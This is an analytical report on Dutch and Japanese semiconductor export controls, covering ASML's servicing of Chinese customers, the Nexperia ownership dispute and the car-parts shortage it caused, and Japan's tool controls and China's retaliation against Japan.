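Roger Dassen gave a much more alarming warning about a servicing ban, which he said could cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to IO+. A loss that large would have to include machine sales as well as servicing revenue. The American bill would stop many of those sales directly, and few factories would buy a machine that its maker could not repair.

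### How Dutch licences treat servicing

The Netherlands controls servicing mostly by requiring a licence to export specially designed parts, software or technology for a restricted machine. The requirement has applied to the newest DUV models since September 2023 and to the older ones since September 2024. The foreign ministry confirmed the rule in written answers to Nieuwsuur (2025), a Dutch television news programme, and said that it judges each application by the goods, their stated use and the user.

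Some parts that a machine needs to run require no licence, because the ministry reasons that buyers can easily get them elsewhere and a control would achieve nothing. The Dutch government has little power over services themselves, except those involving weapons, so it seems that an engineer hired in China can fit an uncontrolled part without Dutch permission. ASML's American employees have less freedom because American limits on services apply to them.

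Companies can get a global licence, which covers a type of goods up to a set value for a year, instead of applying for each shipment. Some global licences name the customers, and officials check those customers. Others name only the destination countries and exclude military users, and the exporter checks its own customers under an approved compliance programme. In October 2025, 41 companies held 55 global licences for China. The ministry had granted 740 dual-use licences of all kinds for China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan over the previous five years, but it does not disclose refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how often it refuses applications to export spare parts to ASML's customers.

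Nieuwsuur identified five ASML deliveries in 2024 to Chinese organisations that it linked to the defence industry. One delivery, to a research institute of the state electronics group CETC, was a part for adjusting a chip machine. ASML told Nieuwsuur that the deliveries were older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence. It also said that a supplier cannot judge which Chinese chipmakers should face controls, because governments are responsible for national security.

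The law gives ASML some support here. Europe's arms embargo on China is a political declaration from 1989, which does not count as an embargo under the dual-use regulation. Exporters of unlisted goods therefore have no duty to report that a Chinese customer may put them to military use, although the ministry says many report it anyway. The Dutch controls cover immersion DUV machines, but many DUV machines are of the older dry type, so Nieuwsuur could not safely infer that the government had licensed the DUV machine for a quantum research academy in Shenzhen.

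ASML does not publish its contracts with Chinese customers, so it is unclear how much service it owes them or for how long. Dutch MPs asked twice in 2026 whether a servicing ban would force the company to break those contracts. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, did not answer directly. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026) he said the effect would depend on the detailed rules and any exceptions.

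ASML would probably be safer if the Dutch government blocked a sale than if the US government did. Under decrees that Beijing issued in 2026, a foreign company could be punished severely for breaking a contract in order to obey sanctions imposed elsewhere. One of the decrees, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* (2026), provides for a list of organisations that help carry out another country's extraterritorial laws. A Dutch rule that binds a Dutch exporter is not extraterritorial, so ASML would have a better legal defence, though Beijing might retaliate anyway. John Brown looked to the British government for similar protection in 1982.

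### Other Dutch chip firms

ASM International, based in Almere, makes machines that deposit very thin films, and the 2023 Dutch rule covers some of them. It competes directly with Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron, so it could permanently lose customers to these rivals if a rule applied to it but not to them. The American controls also affected it sooner than they affected ASML. In October 2022 it told investors that the controls would affect more than 40 percent of its Chinese sales, while ASML expected only a limited direct effect.

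BESI makes packaging machines. The Dutch controls concentrate on earlier stages of chipmaking and have largely spared the company. BESI would have the most to lose if governments extended the controls to packaging, which is increasingly important for AI processors.

NXP, a chipmaker in Eindhoven, is a downstream firm. Its chips go mainly into cars and industrial equipment, and China is its largest market. Most of its chips are made with older processes, and Chinese factories are expanding fastest in that part of the industry. A ban on selling chipmaking tools to those factories would hold back NXP's competitors, but NXP could lose customers if China retaliated. NXP's former subsidiary Nexperia, which the Dutch government seized in 2025, has an even greater stake in trade with China.

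Parts suppliers have less reason than ASML to care where a new machine goes. If a Taiwanese factory buys the machine that a Chinese factory cannot buy, VDL still builds the same module for it. Spare parts for machines already in China have no alternative buyer, so a servicing ban could hurt some suppliers more than a ban on new sales.

These differences have had little visible effect on Dutch policy. ASML's 2024 sales were about eight times those of ASM International and BESI combined, and the United States needs Dutch help most with lithography.

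### Beethoven

ASML's influence shows most clearly in domestic policy. Parties that wanted less immigration did well in the November 2023 election, and parliament had voted to cut a tax break for skilled workers from abroad. About 40 percent of ASML's staff in the Netherlands came from other countries. In January 2024 Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, warned that the company would grow elsewhere if it could not get the people it needed in the Netherlands. In March the newspaper De Telegraaf reported that the cabinet was working in secret, under the name Beethoven, to keep ASML from moving its growth abroad.

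On 28 March 2024 the government announced a €2.5 billion package, mainly for the Eindhoven region. It would pay for housing, transport links, technical education and a stronger electricity grid, with local authorities and companies contributing part of the money. Within a month ASML and the city had signed a letter of intent for a new campus with room for 20,000 workers. The government also later reversed part of the cut to the tax break. ASML planned to start building the campus in 2026. In January of that year, however, it announced a reorganisation that could cut 1,700 jobs, mainly in the Netherlands and the United States, Caixin Global reported.

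The package did not exempt ASML from export controls. The government stopped shipments three months before announcing the package and extended licensing to older machines less than six months afterwards. When Dassen asked how ASML's strategic importance had affected the September decision, Klever referred him to letters about the chip industry, including one on these investments, and said that security interests were decisive in judging licence applications.

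A company's threat to expand abroad is effective when the dispute is about housing or skilled workers, because other countries can offer both. It is much less effective against export controls, because ASML's immersion machines would also need a licence elsewhere in the EU under the common list, and American rules are stricter still. Project Beethoven may have had an indirect effect, since a government that has spent heavily on a company's growth has more to lose from a rule that shrinks it.

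### Protecting a company or keeping control

Critics in Washington think the Dutch government is protecting ASML, its largest technology company, and their best evidence is that Dutch rules on servicing are lighter. Kilcrease (2025) adds in *Choking on Export Controls?* that the Netherlands and Japan never prohibited their citizens from working in chip factories in China. Dutch ministers openly say that companies' revenue and market position are among their concerns.

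Chinese engineers have made Huawei's Ascend AI processors with ASML's older machines by exposing each wafer several times, IO+ notes. This weakens ASML's defence of its sales to China. The company told Nieuwsuur that it sells China old technology that cannot make the most advanced chips.

Ministers say they are defending their right to decide. Sjoerdsma described Dutch policy as "surgical" and based on national security. In a November 2026 statement to parliament about the American bill, he said the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

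The September 2024 decision supports the ministers' account. It gave ASML no obvious commercial benefit, and the company treated it as an administrative change. The state gained more, because it regained the power to decide whether machines could leave its territory. The halt to shipments around New Year 2024 fits neither explanation well, since the government overrode ASML's wishes at Washington's request. Some Dutch critics conclude that their government has been giving in to US pressure for years.

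The two motives usually lead to the same policy. A paper on the website of the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, treats ASML's expertise as a "control point" that makes other countries depend on the Netherlands. A government that sees the company this way will want both to keep it ahead of its competitors and to control its licences.

Servicing offers the best evidence for separating the Dutch government's wish to control its own policy from its concern for ASML's business. Since 2023, the government has been able to refuse controlled parts for the newest DUV machines without giving up any authority to Washington. ChinaTalk's account and McGuire's testimony to Congress both suggest that it has mostly let servicing continue. If they are right, the wish to control its own policy cannot fully explain its restraint, and ASML's business probably influences it more when a restriction would be expensive.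 The government could also sincerely believe, as ASML argues, that cutting off service would speed up Chinese efforts to replace the company. Its motives would be easier to judge if it published how many applications for spare parts it refuses, and for which factories.

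## Nexperia: how carmakers were drawn into a Dutch chip dispute

Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other basic parts that control electric current in cars and industrial equipment. Many of these parts cost a few cents or less, and they do no AI computing. No government had tried to restrict their sale. But in October 2025 a dispute over who should run the company cut off much of the supply, and carmakers that weren't involved had to slow or stop production.

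NXP sold Nexperia to Chinese investors in 2017. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, took a majority stake in 2019 and later owned all of it. Vincent Karremans (2025), then economic affairs minister, gave parliament a timeline of the case in *Bedrijfslevenbeleid*. Britain had forced Nexperia to sell a chip factory in Wales, and Germany had shut it out of subsidy programmes. In late 2023 the company approached the Dutch ministry to discuss how to ease such security concerns. Some possible remedies needed Beijing's consent, so Dutch officials began talking to the Chinese authorities in July 2025.

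### The American rule and the Dutch order

The US had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, but the listing did not cover its subsidiary Nexperia. On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half-owned by listed ones, including Nexperia. The rule was meant to stop listed companies from avoiding the restrictions by buying through subsidiaries.

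The next day Karremans invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law. The order let him block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Many reports called this a seizure, but Karremans insisted that the state was only supervising the company, and ordinary production could continue.

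The official timeline suggests that the conduct of Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, prompted the order, although the timing made some Dutch MPs suspect that Washington was behind it. On 18 September the ministry heard that Zhang was moving money, technology and intellectual property to a foreign company he controlled. He also had advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites. Karremans decided in principle to intervene on 25 September, four days before the American rule came out.

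The United States probably still influenced events. The MP Laurens Dassen said in a debate that American officials had warned in June that Zhang had no future at the company (Tweede Kamer, *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal later found signs that Zhang had changed Nexperia's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" and had stopped keeping to agreements with the ministry (*Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*). If so, Zhang changed how he ran the company because he expected the American rule, and the Dutch government reacted to that change.

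Several Nexperia directors took their own case against Zhang to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam court that handles company disputes. The chamber suspended him within days and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. These measures were legally separate from the minister's order and lasted much longer.

### Why a plant in Dongguan mattered to carmakers

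Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and ships them to Asia, where other plants cut them into chips, package them and test them. Before the dispute, the plant in Dongguan, in southern China, handled about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments, its Chinese management said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Plants in Malaysia, the Philippines and the Chinese city of Wuxi handled the rest.

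On 4 October China began requiring export licences for chips leaving Nexperia's Chinese sites. Chips made from Hamburg wafers and finished in China now needed Beijing's permission to reach German car factories. Karremans told the Tweede Kamer that officials had considered various scenarios beforehand and had designed the order not to affect normal production and exports. The order itself restricted neither, but it gave Beijing a reason to stop the exports.

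A modern car contains hundreds of these parts, and a carmaker usually cannot finish the car if one is missing. Other companies make similar chips, but a carmaker has to test and approve a new supplier's parts first. ACEA, the association of European carmakers, warned on 16 October that approving new suppliers and building up their production would take several months, while stocks would last only a few weeks. This gap gave Beijing leverage, which would have been far weaker if the industry had kept half a year's supply.

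The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025), a letter to parliament, acknowledged that slow and uncertain licensing had stopped production at some companies. Honda halted its plant in Celaya, Mexico, in late October and cut output in the United States and Canada. It told investors in November that it would lose about 110,000 vehicles and 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) in operating profit to the shortage, or about $9,000 per vehicle. Nissan set aside 25 billion yen for the risk. The German parts maker Bosch put some workers on shorter hours.

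Carmakers organised quickly. Nexperia warned customers around 10 October that it could no longer guarantee deliveries, and within a week ACEA issued a public warning and asked all the countries involved for a quick and practical solution. The Japanese carmakers' association made a similar appeal, and its American counterpart warned that production in the United States was at risk. The associations wanted any agreement that would release the chips. In these statements they did not take sides over who should run Nexperia or ask The Hague to withdraw its order.

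### The truce and the Dutch retreat

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Two days later the White House announced that China would let exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants resume. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended several measures of its own, including some export controls on critical minerals.

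The Dutch government had been talking to both sides but was not a party to the deal. Its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) said that China and the United States had "informed" it of their agreement, and welcomed the resumption of supplies. The government had also been seeking an exemption for Nexperia from the American rule, but the truce removed the immediate need for one by suspending the rule for every company, including subsidiaries of listed Chinese firms that had nothing to do with cars. Washington therefore gave up, at least for a year, a tool for enforcing its chip controls.

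Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and called China's steps to restore supply "a show of goodwill", according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved production equipment or knowledge between sites. The suspension did not give operational control back to Wingtech, because the court's measures remained in force. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands suspends Nexperia takeover order as China eases export curbs* incorrectly reported that it did.

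The carmakers' losses clearly mattered to Karremans. He told parliament in a letter that his main priority was to restart supply and so relieve businesses' most urgent worries. Critics at home blamed him for the shortage. Dassen, who accepted that some intervention had been necessary, said the decision had set "the whole of European industry" on fire. Yet Karremans kept the order in force for more than six weeks after China blocked the exports, and suspended it only once Beijing had started approving them. If pressure from carmakers had been enough to make him back down, he would more likely have done so in October, when they did not know when the chips would return.

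The truce fits the timing better. Before The Hague had conceded anything, Beijing had promised Washington that exports would resume. But the truce alone does not explain why Karremans suspended the order 18 days after the White House announcement, when chips were already moving. His letter suggests that he did it to keep them moving. He wrote that a suspension would help the talks with Beijing, and that he was relying on China to keep granting licences to companies in every country. Carmakers depended on those licences, which gave him a reason to make the concession.

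Suspending the order was also a small concession, because the court had already removed Zhang and taken away Wingtech's voting power. Karremans cited the court's measures and the company's improved conduct as reasons for the suspension. Without the court's measures, he would have had to choose between protecting Nexperia's European factories and protecting its customers.

The truce therefore looks like the more important cause, while the carmakers' needs seem to explain why the Dutch government wanted to settle. Carmakers may also have had more influence in Washington than in The Hague. The United States had its own car plants to protect, which could help explain why a deal between Trump and Xi covered a Dutch company's diodes.

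### A company in two halves

The Dutch suspension did not restore normal supply. In late October Nexperia's headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the Chinese unit had broken its payment terms, so even with export licences the plant was running out of chips to package. ACEA warned that the problem would last "as long as there are restrictions on the export of wafers to China", according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025). Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption* reported that the Dutch management published an open letter on 27 November asking the Chinese unit to talk. Honda announced further stoppages in Japan and China around the new year. By this stage the two governments could do little directly, because the shortage came from a dispute inside the company.

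Carmakers gradually found ways around the shortage. Vimal's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe, keeps interim controls in place* (2026) reported no sign of a new shortage in February 2026. In March, the law firm CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) noted that car companies had found solutions but that the incident had exposed a broader problem.

During the December debate, Dassen asked how long China would need to make the missing wafers itself. In August 2026, less than a year after the cut-off, the chief executive of Nexperia's Chinese unit announced that nearly all its chip production was now local. The unit had moved to larger, 12-inch wafers made by Chinese partners and had shipped more than 40 billion chips in 11 months, according to *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site.

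The recovery was probably less complete than the announcement implied. In September the unit's management told Yicai Global that Dongguan was still "gradually recovering" and that its three main product lines would have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. Nexperia as a whole had shipped more than 110 billion chips a year. If 70 percent of them passed through Dongguan, the plant would have handled about 70 billion in 11 months, so 40 billion is a little over half its former volume, which is still a fast recovery. By cutting off the wafers, the headquarters gave its Chinese unit a strong reason to replace them, and Europe may have lost some of the mutual dependence that Karremans had said he wanted to preserve.

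The Dutch side has meanwhile expanded its capacity outside China, according to *Nexperia-Streit lässt zwei Lieferketten entstehen* (Christa, 2026). Its revenue grew again in the third quarter (Nieuws.nl, *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak*, 2026). But Stefan Tilger, Nexperia's interim chief executive, said in November 2026 that the company was "totally oversubscribed" and that carmakers were suffering badly. This time he blamed AI, saying that data centres were absorbing manufacturing capacity and that some competitors had moved away from simple chips (Claims Journal, *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain*, 2026).

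### The courts and the January deadline

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended, and said the minister's order had played no role in its decision. Wingtech sued Nexperia in Dongguan in May, demanding 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of control. In August Wingtech announced that the Chinese court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia then sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own former Chinese unit in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

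On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims it had made in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal force in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Wingtech has little left to lose in the short term, because its revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026.

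The United States extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China extended its side of the truce to the same date, including its waivers for exports of certain critical minerals.

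If the rule returned in January, Nexperia would come under it again, because the court transferred Wingtech's shares only temporarily and Wingtech's subsidiary still owns them. Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia peilt interesse in verkoop van aandelen* (2026) reported that in November the court-appointed director and the share administrator began asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Selling a majority would take Nexperia outside the rule if the buyers had no links to listed companies, but after a minority sale it would still need an American exemption. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says the two officials have also proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the group, but the officials deny planning to divide the company.

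## Japan: toolmakers, carmakers and Chinese retaliation

In 2024, a year before carmakers lost their supply of Nexperia's chips, Toyota reportedly warned Japanese officials that China could cut off minerals the company needs to build cars if Japan set stricter limits on exports of chipmaking tools. Japan tightened its rules anyway, though less than Washington wanted. China did restrict exports to Japan in January 2026, but that followed a dispute over Taiwan.

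### Twenty-three tools and no named country

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) writes Japan's export controls and looks after the industries they affect. In February 2023, weeks after the understanding with Washington and The Hague, a reporter asked its minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, whether taking part would harm Japan. The reporter argued that an earlier agreement with the United States had crushed Japanese chipmaking after the 1980s. Nishimura replied that METI had asked companies about the American rules and had heard of no significant direct impact, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). He blamed the industry's decline partly on companies that kept their research closed to outsiders, and partly on a government that had avoided large investments because Washington disliked them. He said the government was now funding such investments,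 including one in Rapidus, a new company that aims to make the most advanced chips.

METI proposed a list of 23 items in March. According to its overview of the rule, the list covered four kinds of lithography tool, three for etching, three for cleaning and one for heating wafers, as well as deposition and inspection tools. The controls also cover software written for these tools and the technology needed to design or build them. Taipei Times (2023) reported that about ten companies would need licences and that the list was broader than expected.

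Nishimura told reporters that Japan had no particular country in mind and would keep permitting exports with no risk of military use. He expected a limited effect on Japanese companies (METI's transcript). METI presented the list as a supplement to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is also neutral between countries. A Japanese official told Reuters that American rules naming China caused "an odd discomfort" and that controlling the item was enough (reported by Verdict). Neutral wording also lets METI refuse a sale to a Chinese factory without announcing a policy towards China, but it leaves outsiders with no published standard for judging how strict METI is.

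### What industry asked for

In April 2023, CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls, sent METI its comments, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023). CISTEC praised the ministry for listing particular tools instead of restricting everything an advanced factory might use, as the United States had done. It also welcomed the easier licences for South Korea and Taiwan, which kept the controls from disrupting supply among friendly countries.

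CISTEC's requests were mostly about how METI would apply the list. It wanted companies to be able to maintain and supply spare parts for machines they had already sold, on the same terms as Dutch companies. It asked for flexibility on tools that also make older chips and on factories in China owned by Japanese or allied companies. It also wanted Washington to exempt Japan from the foreign direct product rule, because even working out whether the rule applied was expensive.

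CISTEC asked for one more restriction, an official list of buyers to avoid. Exporters can rarely find out whether a factory's chips end up in weapons, and Chinese data laws limit what customers may tell them. A company that refuses a customer because of an American list may also face legal action under Chinese law. With a Japanese list, it could say that it was obeying its own government. ASML has a similar reason to prefer Dutch rules to American ones.

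METI kept all 23 items, but companies later got some of the other things they wanted. Washington exempted Japan from its expanded rule on foreign tools, and according to McGuire, Japan continued to allow most servicing. It is hard to attribute either result to the lobbying, because METI had its own reasons to keep American law out of Japan and to avoid provoking China.

### What Japan has added since

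The table shows the main changes that affect chips. Hamamoto (2026) counts four rounds of controls in *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*, but leaves out the September 2024 additions described in Baker McKenzie's *Japan updates Listed Controlled Items to include sensitive items*.

| In force from | Main additions |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | 23 kinds of chipmaking tool |
| September 2024 | Electron microscopes for imaging chips; technology for the newest transistor design |
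| May 2025 | AI chips; more etching, cleaning and inspection tools; upgrade equipment for DUV immersion machines; EUV masks |
| October 2025 | Checks on who buys ordinary chips and certain other goods |
| February 2026 | Equipment containing certain programmable chips |

The May 2025 round matters most for AI. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) lists tools that etch vertical holes through silicon, which makers of high-bandwidth memory need to connect stacked chips. It also sets a threshold for AI processors. A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, so two processors that each perform 200 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers score 6,400 together. A chip needs a licence if it scores at least 6,000 and can also exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips.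 Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip that the United States restricts, scores about 5,000, below the Japanese threshold.

The control on upgrade equipment comes closest to what the US government wants on servicing. It covers equipment that makes an installed DUV immersion machine faster and more precise, but not ordinary repairs.

The October 2025 change gave CISTEC part of the buyer list it had asked for. METI acted after investigators found Japanese parts in Russian weapons, according to its *Update on Japan's Export Controls* (2025). Exporters of certain goods must now check whether a buyer in a country such as China makes conventional weapons, and METI's list of suspect organisations grew to 835. The goods covered include ordinary chips but apparently not chipmaking tools. When a company asked about this during the public consultation, METI answered that goods outside the listed customs codes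 don't need the check. Another commenter thanked the ministry for keeping the list of goods short. Japan therefore still has no general rule against supplying an advanced Chinese chip factory.

### Different stakes in the same controls

Tokyo Electron has the most Chinese business at risk. Screen, which specialises in cleaning machines, and Kokusai Electric, which makes deposition machines, sell to the same kinds of factory. Nikon is ASML's only established competitor in immersion lithography, so the 2023 list covers its best machines. Canon sells older kinds of lithography machine, for which Chinese demand was strong after 2022. It also makes nanoimprint machines, which stamp a circuit pattern onto a wafer, and METI added the more precise ones to the list in 2025. Advantest makes machines that test finished chips, and Disco makes machines that cut and grind wafers. Both companies' machines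 are used mostly in the later stages of production, which Japan has largely left uncontrolled.

Japan's chemical companies have more leverage over Chinese chip factories than most of its toolmakers do, but Tokyo has restricted them less. Japanese firms such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu dominate the market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern. None of the 23 items Japan added to its export controls is a photoresist. METI requires companies to notify it before they transfer photoresist technology abroad, which protects Japanese know-how but lets companies keep selling the photoresist itself.

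Japan's government could restrict sales of chip chemicals to China, as it did to South Korea in 2019. It probably holds back because the effect would be severe. A factory that can't buy new machines can keep running its old ones, but it uses photoresist every day and can't store it for long. A ban could stop production of ordinary chips as well as advanced ones within months, and Beijing would have strong reason to retaliate on the same scale.

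Japanese chipmakers have less to lose from the controls. Kioxia makes flash memory in Japan and gains when its Chinese rival YMTC cannot buy tools. Unlike Samsung and SK Hynix, it has no large factories in China to protect. Sony's image sensors need less advanced processes, and many go into smartphones. Sony gains little from controls on tools and could lose Chinese customers in a wider dispute.

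Rapidus has no Chinese sales and depends on American chip technology and Dutch EUV machines, which gives it a strong interest in good relations with Washington. By February 2026 the government had invested 100 billion yen in the company, and 32 investors, most of them private, had put in 167.6 billion yen, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). Toyota, Sony and Kioxia were among the founding shareholders, so a company that fears Chinese retaliation may also have money in a project that needs American help.

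### The Toyota warning

Bloomberg reported in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024) that Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened severe economic retaliation if Tokyo further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking tools. It also reported that Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that Beijing might respond by cutting off minerals essential for making cars.

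The claim comes from unnamed people familiar with the talks. A Toyota spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied it, saying only that the company always looks for the best way to obtain minerals and other supplies. Reuters repeated Bloomberg's story in *China warns Japan of retaliation over potential new chip curbs* and got no reply from Toyota. No other newsroom seems to have confirmed the claim independently.

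The account is still plausible. China suspended rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 after a clash at sea, and in 2023 it restricted exports of gallium, germanium and graphite. Toyota also had good access to officials because it had invested in the chip factory TSMC was building in Kumamoto, in southern Japan. Leonard and colleagues reported that American officials took the fear of a mineral cutoff seriously enough to discuss with Tokyo how to secure its supply. Such help could make new controls easier for a government to defend at home.

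Japan added more tools to its list in May 2025 despite the warning, but it held back on servicing, which was at the centre of the 2024 talks. That outcome suited both Toyota and Tokyo Electron, which earns money from maintaining its machines, so it cannot show which company had more influence. Toyota's involvement may have mattered most because it let officials present a toolmaker's interest as a concern for Japanese industry as a whole.

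### Why sales to China fell

Sales to China by Japan's five largest makers of chip equipment fell to 1.47 trillion yen ($9.1 billion) in the year to March 2026, the first fall on record, according to Nikkei figures in TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). The article gives the drop as 10 percent in one place and 12 percent in another, which implies a decline of between 160 and 200 billion yen. Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai's combined sales to China fell by nearly 20 percent, while Advantest's rose by about 20 percent and Disco's by almost 10 percent.

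China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose steeply, then fell. The figures in the table come from Fortune (2023), TrendForce and Global Times' *Japanese chip equipment sales to China fall 10%, as curbs 'backfire'* (2026).

| Quarter | China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales |
|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 24% |
| July–September 2023 | 43% |
| April–June 2024 | 50% |
| January–March 2025 | 34% |
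| April–June 2025 | 39% |
| January–March 2026 | 27% |

Japan's controls don't fit this pattern well. The share nearly doubled around the time the 2023 list took effect, because Chinese factories were buying older tools that needed no licence. It had already dropped from 50 to 34 percent before the May 2025 additions. The additions may have contributed to the later decline, since they cover etching and cleaning tools of the kind that Tokyo Electron and Screen sell. But if controls were the main cause, the American company Lam should have done worse than Tokyo Electron, because it faces stricter rules. Lam got 43 percent of its revenue from China in the quarter to September 2025, 26 percent in the June 2026 quarter and 35 percent in the next, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026).

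Competition from Chinese toolmakers fits the fall in Japanese sales better. TrendForce, citing the Japanese site Newswitch, reported that Chinese chipmakers must now buy more than half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers, and that the target for older kinds of chip may reach about 70 percent by 2027. Tom's Hardware put the Chinese-made share of equipment above 30 percent. Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching, deposition and cleaning, where Japanese sales fell. They may be less of a threat to Advantest and Disco, but those two also face fewer export controls, so comparing them with other Japanese toolmakers can't show whether competition or export controls caused the fall. Chinese buyers had also stocked up heavily in 2023 and 2024 and needed fewer machines afterwards.

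Export controls may have caused some of this competition. An analyst told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Japan's curbs had backfired by pushing Chinese firms to develop substitutes. The controls probably sped up that effort, but Beijing would have wanted its own toolmakers anyway, and YMTC had begun replacing American technology by 2019, well before Japan's curbs.

Demand for AI chips explains less of the recent fall in Tokyo Electron's China share than one might expect. If the company's Chinese sales fell by 20 percent, like those of the three wafer-processing firms together, its China share would drop from 34 to 27 percent even if total sales stayed flat. Sales elsewhere would need to grow by only about 10 percent to keep the total flat. This matches TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Reportedly Sees China Sales Dropping to 30% in 2025* (2025), which quotes the company's president,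 Toshiki Kawai, as saying that AI demand was helping to offset the dip in China.

Demand from AI has since much more than made up for the lost sales. In October 2026 Tokyo Electron forecast that its operating profit would rise by 87 percent to 1.17 trillion yen, according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026). The increase, about 540 billion yen, is roughly three times the revenue that all five companies together lost in China the year before. AI also helped Kokusai's quarterly revenue rise by 35.5 percent, according to EconoTimes' *KOKUSAI ELECTRIC Revenue Rises 35.5% on Chip Equipment Sales* (2026). Suppliers of materials are doing well too, including Resonac, the subject of EconoTimes' *Japan's Resonac Sees Core Profit Rise 136% as Chip Materials Demand Grows* (2026). Toolmakers could become much more hostile to controls if AI investment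 slowed.

### China's measures against Japan

In November 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify Japanese military action. Within two months, China imposed trade measures against Japan. The table lists them alongside China's earlier responses to chip controls.

| Date | China's action | Target | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | All countries | Chip controls, mainly American |
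| 2024 | Private threats of retaliation | Japan | Possible new limits on tools and servicing |
| April 2025 | Public threat of "necessary measures" | Japan | New Japanese chip controls |
| 6 January 2026 | Ban on dual-use exports that could strengthen Japan's military | Japan | Taiwan |
| 24 February 2026 | Export ban for 20 organisations, stricter checks for 20 more | Japan | Taiwan |
| 7 September 2026 | Anti-dumping deposits of up to 99.2 percent on dichlorosilane | Japan | Probably Taiwan, perhaps also protection of Chinese producers |

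The January ban covers all dual-use goods, which are goods with both civilian and military uses. It applies to the armed forces and to any other user or use that adds to Japan's military strength. METI (2026) objects that this wording is too vague for companies to know what they may still buy. The February ban also stops people in other countries from passing Chinese dual-use goods to the 20 listed organisations, most of which work in defence or aerospace. The 20 organisations on the watch list include the electronics maker TDK and the carmaker Subaru, which Beijing may have chosen because it also builds aircraft. When a reporter asked whether rare earths were covered, Akazawa, now the METI minister, said the details were still unclear.

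The September measure does concern the chip industry, because chipmakers use dichlorosilane, a gas, to form silicon films. Chinese importers must pay the antidumping deposits, so the measure also raises costs for Chinese factories that still buy from Japan. Jiji Press' *Japan Urges China to Withdraw Antidumping Measures* (2026) nevertheless described it as apparently part of the campaign over Takaichi's remarks.

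The order of events supports that reading. Japan restricted chip-related goods in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Beijing protested the significant restrictions and in April 2025 promised to protect its interests, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Vows to Respond to Japan's Chips Export Controls* (2025). But METI's review of Chinese trade measures describes no export ban aimed only at Japan before January 2026. The wording of that ban and the choice of defence companies also point to Taiwan. Timing alone would be weaker evidence, because China banned Japanese seafood a month after the 2023 tool controls took effect but gave the release of treated water from the Fukushima nuclear plant as its reason.

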